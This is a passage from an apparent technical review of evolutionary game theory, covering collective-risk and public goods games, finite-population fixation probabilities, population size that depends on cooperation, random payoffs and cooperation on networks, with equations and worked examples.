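Mixtures also arise when a group needs a minimum number of contributors. Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy of the commons*, modelled such a problem with climate negotiations in mind. Each of n players starts with an endowment of 1, and cooperators give up a fraction c of it. If at least m members contribute, all keep what they have left. Otherwise the whole group loses everything with probability q, called the risk. In a group with k cooperators, a defector therefore expects 1 if k ≥ m and 1 − q otherwise, and a cooperator expects c less.

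As in the earlier game with a minimum number of contributors, a contribution matters only when it is decisive, and it then saves the player an expected loss of q. In a large population with a share x of cooperators, the payoff gap is

$$\delta(x) = q\binom{n-1}{m-1}x^{m-1}(1-x)^{n-m} - c.$$

With n = 6, m = 3 and c = 0.1, the first term is at most 0.35q, so defectors always earn more if the risk is below 0.29. At a risk of 1, cooperators earn more than defectors when their share is between 12% and 74%. Selection therefore moves the share towards a stable mixture at 74% if it starts above 12%, and towards zero if it starts below. At a risk of 0.5, these two shares are 20% and 63%.

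For a finite population, Santos and Pacheco use the *gradient of selection*, the chance that the number of cooperators rises in the next step minus the chance that it falls. Under the Fermi rule,

$$G(i) = T_i^+ - T_i^- = \frac{i}{N}\,\frac{N-i}{N}\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{w\,\delta(i)}{2}\right).$$

The gradient serves the same purpose as the replicator equation and has the same barrier and stable mixture. In a population of 50 at a risk of 1, it is negative up to 7 cooperators, positive from 8 to 35, and negative again above 35. Judging by the gradient alone, the starting number of cooperators should determine whether cooperation survives.

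Santos and Pacheco found from the stationary distribution that, at high risk with w = 5 and μ = 0.01, the population spends most of its time in mixtures where cooperators prevail, wherever it starts. This happens because selection opposes the return to defection much more strongly than the initial rise of cooperation. Starting from universal defection, the payoff gaps against cooperators add up to 0.47, so a lone cooperator's lineage reaches the stable mixture 1.3% of the time, not much less often than a neutral mutant would take over. For a fall from 35 cooperators to 7, the gaps against defectors add up to about 4. Multiplying these sums by w gives exponents of 2.4 and 20, so a return to defection is extremely rare. For the same reason, Pacheco, Vasconcelos and Santos (2014), in *Climate change governance, cooperation and self-organization*, recommend reading the gradient together with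 the stationary distribution.

Here, by contrast, fixation probabilities overestimate cooperation. A lone cooperator takes over with probability 0.013 and a lone defector with probability 7 × 10⁻⁸, so the rare-mutation chain predicts nearly universal cooperation. At a mutation rate of 0.01, however, the population stays near 35 cooperators out of 50.

Santos and Pacheco also found that cooperation does best in small groups, even if the required number of contributors grows with the group. When half of the members have to contribute, the replicator equation allows a mixture only if the ratio of cost to risk, c/q, stays below these limits:

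| Group size n | 4 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c/q must be below | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

Santos and Pacheco conclude that many regional agreements may work better than a single world summit. Small groups have an advantage in the model because a single contribution is more likely to be decisive in them. This advantage is less certain for the climate, because each group in the model protects its members by reaching its own target, whereas no region can secure a stable climate for itself. Santos and Pacheco describe the model as a bare metaphor, without many of the complexities of human decisions.

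The risk and the cost are fixed in this game. In *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games*, both change with the players' behaviour, and the outcome can again depend on the starting conditions. Some lead to universal defection with the highest risk and cost, and others lead to a lasting mixture of cooperators and defectors in which the cooperators meet the target at the lowest cost.

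### When finite and infinite models agree

The examples raise the question of which replicator equilibria have a counterpart in a finite population. Chalub and Souza (2026), in *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics*, address it for the Moran process and games with any number of players. They use a *fitness potential*, which in the notation of this section is

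$$V(x) = -\int_0^x \delta(y)\,dy.$$

The replicator equation always moves the population downhill on this curve. Stable mixtures are its valleys and unstable ones its peaks. In a large population with weak selection, the chance that cooperators take over from a share x is approximately

$$\phi(x) = \frac{\int_0^x e^{wN\,V(y)}\,dy}{\int_0^1 e^{wN\,V(y)}\,dy}.$$

As wN grows, the highest point of the curve dominates the integrals, so the fixation probability jumps from 0 to 1 at that point and is almost flat elsewhere. Chalub and Souza call the two models compatible if all starting mixes that flow to the same stable mixture have the same fixation probability, strictly between 0 and 1. The effect of the starting mix then disappears before chance determines which strategy wins.

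Many stable mixtures fail this test. If the curve's only valley lies between the two uniform populations, it passes only if its two ends are equally high. In the game with diminishing returns, V is 0 at universal defection and 0.2 at universal cooperation, so the fixation probability is close to zero from almost every mixture. Even with 38 cooperators out of 100, it is only 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. In a two-player game the curve is a parabola, and its ends are equally high only if the stable mixture is half and half. Chalub and Souza accordingly find that a finite-population model with a stable mixture at any other proportion needs interactions among more than two players, possibly many more.

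This test concerns where the population ends up, and Chalub and Souza note that they do not study how the process unfolds over time. The mixture in the example fails the test but still lasts for 300 million steps. The duration or the stationary distribution is therefore a better guide to what an observer would see than the plateau in the fixation probability.

### Populations whose size depends on cooperation

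Yeast cells that break down sugar for their neighbours can also make the whole population larger. The Moran and Wright–Fisher processes exclude this growth because they hold the population size, N, constant.

Constable, Rogers and colleagues (2016), in *Demographic noise can reverse the direction of deterministic selection*, showed that when population size can change, chance can favour producers of a public good even though the deterministic equations favour non-producers. This can happen if producers appreciably raise the number of individuals the environment can support. Random births and deaths have less effect in a larger population, so a population of producers is better protected against chance takeovers than a population of non-producers.

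A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a population of defectors settles at $N_D$ individuals and a population of cooperators at $N_C$, with sizes in between for mixtures in proportion to the share of cooperators. Each individual reproduces about once per generation, and cooperators grow more slowly than defectors by a small rate s. The standard diffusion approximation gives

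$$\frac{\rho_C}{\rho_D} \approx \frac{N_C}{N_D}\;e^{-s(N_C+N_D)/2}.$$

The first factor favours cooperators because a lone mutant makes up a larger share of a smaller population. If the population has 100 members when all defect and 150 when all cooperate, cooperation is favoured only if s is below 0.3%. With sizes of 10 and 100, the limit is 4%. The reversal therefore needs small populations, a very small s or a large effect of cooperation on population size.

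The result also depends on how mutants arise. If every individual mutates at the same rate, a population of 150 cooperators produces 1.5 times as many mutants as a population of 100 defectors, which cancels the first factor in the long-run shares. *Social evolution under demographic stochasticity* (2019) reports simulations of cost-free traits in which the traits that prevailed were not simply those that gave the largest population, because population size is only one part of the ratio that determines the outcome.

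McAvoy, Fraiman and colleagues (2018), in *Public goods games in populations with fluctuating size*, let the whole population die out. Everybody belongs to one group, and each individual has a random number of offspring. In a population of size N with a share x of cooperators, the averages are

$$F_C = f_N\,(1-c+rcx),\qquad F_D = f_N\,(1+rcx).$$

Here $f_N$ is the number of offspring the environment allows each individual without the public good, and it falls as the population grows. A cooperator gives up a fraction c of it. With $f_N$ = 1 − N/10,000, r = 2 and c = 0.05, defectors on their own average fewer than one offspring at every population size, so they die out. Cooperators on their own average 1.05 times as many offspring as defectors would at the same population size, and they level off at about 476 individuals.

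In a mixed population defectors always have more offspring than cooperators, and in simulations they outcompeted the cooperators about 85% of the time. But populations of defectors soon died out, so an observer who sampled the surviving populations would find only cooperators, even though selection opposes cooperation in mixed populations. McAvoy and colleagues call this a survivorship bias. The fixation probability alone does not reveal it, because defectors first take over and the population then dies out in the same run.

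With a steady supply of mutants, cooperators and defectors can persist together if the public good is valuable enough. If the population changes size, selection can then raise the number of cooperators while lowering their share. For example, 200 cooperators in a population of 1,000 are more than 50 in a population of 100, but they make up a fifth of the population instead of half. The two measures are guaranteed to agree only when N is fixed, so a study of a population that changes size should report both.

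Some changes in population size do not require new measures. In a 2015 model by Huang, Hauert and Traulsen, individuals compete for resources, population size fluctuates, and cooperators and defectors grow at different rates in isolation. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* (Czuppon and Traulsen, 2018) studies a related model in which both types have the same net growth rate and payoffs determine how strongly individuals compete. It derives a formula for the fixation probability under weak selection. The mutant's success depends mainly on its death rate from competition with residents, which matters most while the mutant is rare.

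A model with constant N may be inadequate if uniform populations of cooperators and defectors settle at different sizes, or if either population cannot sustain itself. If the two settle at about the same size, such a model is usually adequate.

### Payoffs that vary at random

The return on a public good can depend on weather, prices or the supply of nutrients. This variation itself affects selection, and a model that uses only average payoffs omits this effect.

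Kroumi, Martin and Lessard (2022), in *Evolution of cooperation with respect to fixation probabilities in multi-player games*, studied random payoffs in a finite well-mixed population. A single cooperator is more likely to take over if defectors' payoffs vary together more strongly, or if cooperators' payoffs vary together less strongly. The reverse holds for a single defector. In social dilemmas with random costs and benefits, cooperation evolves most easily when groups are small, when the cost and benefit vary little, and when they rise and fall together, which steadies a cooperator's net payoff.

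Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments*, reached a different conclusion for pairwise games. In each step, one random disturbance changes the payoffs of everybody in the population. With exponential fitness, the replicator equation for a large population becomes

$$\dot{x} = w\,x(1-x)\left[\delta(x) + w\left(\tfrac12 - x\right)\sigma^2(x)\right],$$

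where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the payoff gap between cooperators and defectors. The new term favours whichever strategy is rarer. Suppose that cooperators make up 10% of the population and that their fitness is either e times that of defectors or 1/e times, with equal probability. The next individual to reproduce is then a cooperator with probability 0.23 in a good round and 0.04 in a bad one. The average is 0.136, more than the 0.1 that cooperators would have without the variation.

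Wang and colleagues found that cooperators and defectors can coexist stably in a prisoner's dilemma with enough noise. Since the linear public goods game is equivalent to a set of pairwise games, the equation also applies to it when r varies at random. The payoff gap then has variance $\sigma^2 = c^2\,\mathrm{Var}(r)/n^2$, and a stable mixture exists if $w\sigma^2$ exceeds 2|δ|. With n = 5, c = 1, w = 0.1 and an average r of 3, the standard deviation of r must exceed about 14. At a standard deviation of 20, the mixture has 25% cooperators. For r to vary this much, contributions would often have to do great harm, so moderate noise does not change the conclusion about the linear game.

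The disagreement with Kroumi and colleagues comes down to the fitness function. Their results have the signs expected under linear fitness, where a good round for the whole population reduces the weight of each payoff difference. In the linear game, cooperators do better relative to defectors when r is high, but these are the rounds when everyone's payoff is high. Expanding linear fitness 1 + wπ to second order in w gives

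$$\dot{x} \approx w\,x(1-x)\left[\delta - \frac{w\,c^2\,x\,\mathrm{Var}(r)}{n}\right]$$

for the effect of a varying r. The noise now always works against cooperators. Exponential fitness cancels whatever everyone's payoffs have in common, so only the variation in the gap remains. A modeller who includes random payoffs should therefore justify the fitness function, or report results for both. The variation is negligible in either case if w times the variance in the bracket is small compared with |δ|.

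Environments can also switch between distinct states. Baron and Galla (2018), in *How successful are mutants in multiplayer games with fluctuating environments*, considered three-player games in a population of 50 with two environments. A mixture with 30% mutants is stable and one with 70% is unstable in the first environment, and the reverse is true in the second. Successful takeovers can be faster when the environment switches than in either environment alone. A mutant lineage can settle at 30% in the first environment, rise towards 70% when a switch makes the 30% mixture unstable, and go on to fixation after the environment switches back. Averaging the two environments into a single game would miss both the periods spent near a stable mixture and the escapes from it.

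### Groups of neighbours

All these cases assume that anyone may meet anyone. The thresholds for r change on a network, where each individual forms a group with its neighbours and also plays in the groups that they form. Wang and Su (2026), in *Public goods games on any population structure*, derived the value of r above which a lone cooperator's fixation probability exceeds the neutral benchmark under weak selection, for any network. On a large star, where one hub is linked to many outer members, r has to exceed only 4. On a square lattice with groups of nine, r has to exceed about 5.8 if neighbours compete to replace an individual that dies, compared with 9 in a large well-mixed population. Among all 12,111 networks of three to eight individuals, only the fully connected ones never favour cooperation, because they correspond to the extreme case n = N described earlier. Real networks were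 less favourable to cooperation than the best theoretical ones. On the alliance network of 16 tribes in New Guinea, where a tribe has 7.25 neighbours on average, r has to exceed about 13 to 17, depending on the update rule and on whether payoffs from different groups are averaged or summed. A fixation probability calculated for a well-mixed population can therefore give the wrong answer about whether selection favours cooperation among people who interact mainly with neighbours. When the network is known, simulations or Wang and Su's formula should be used instead.
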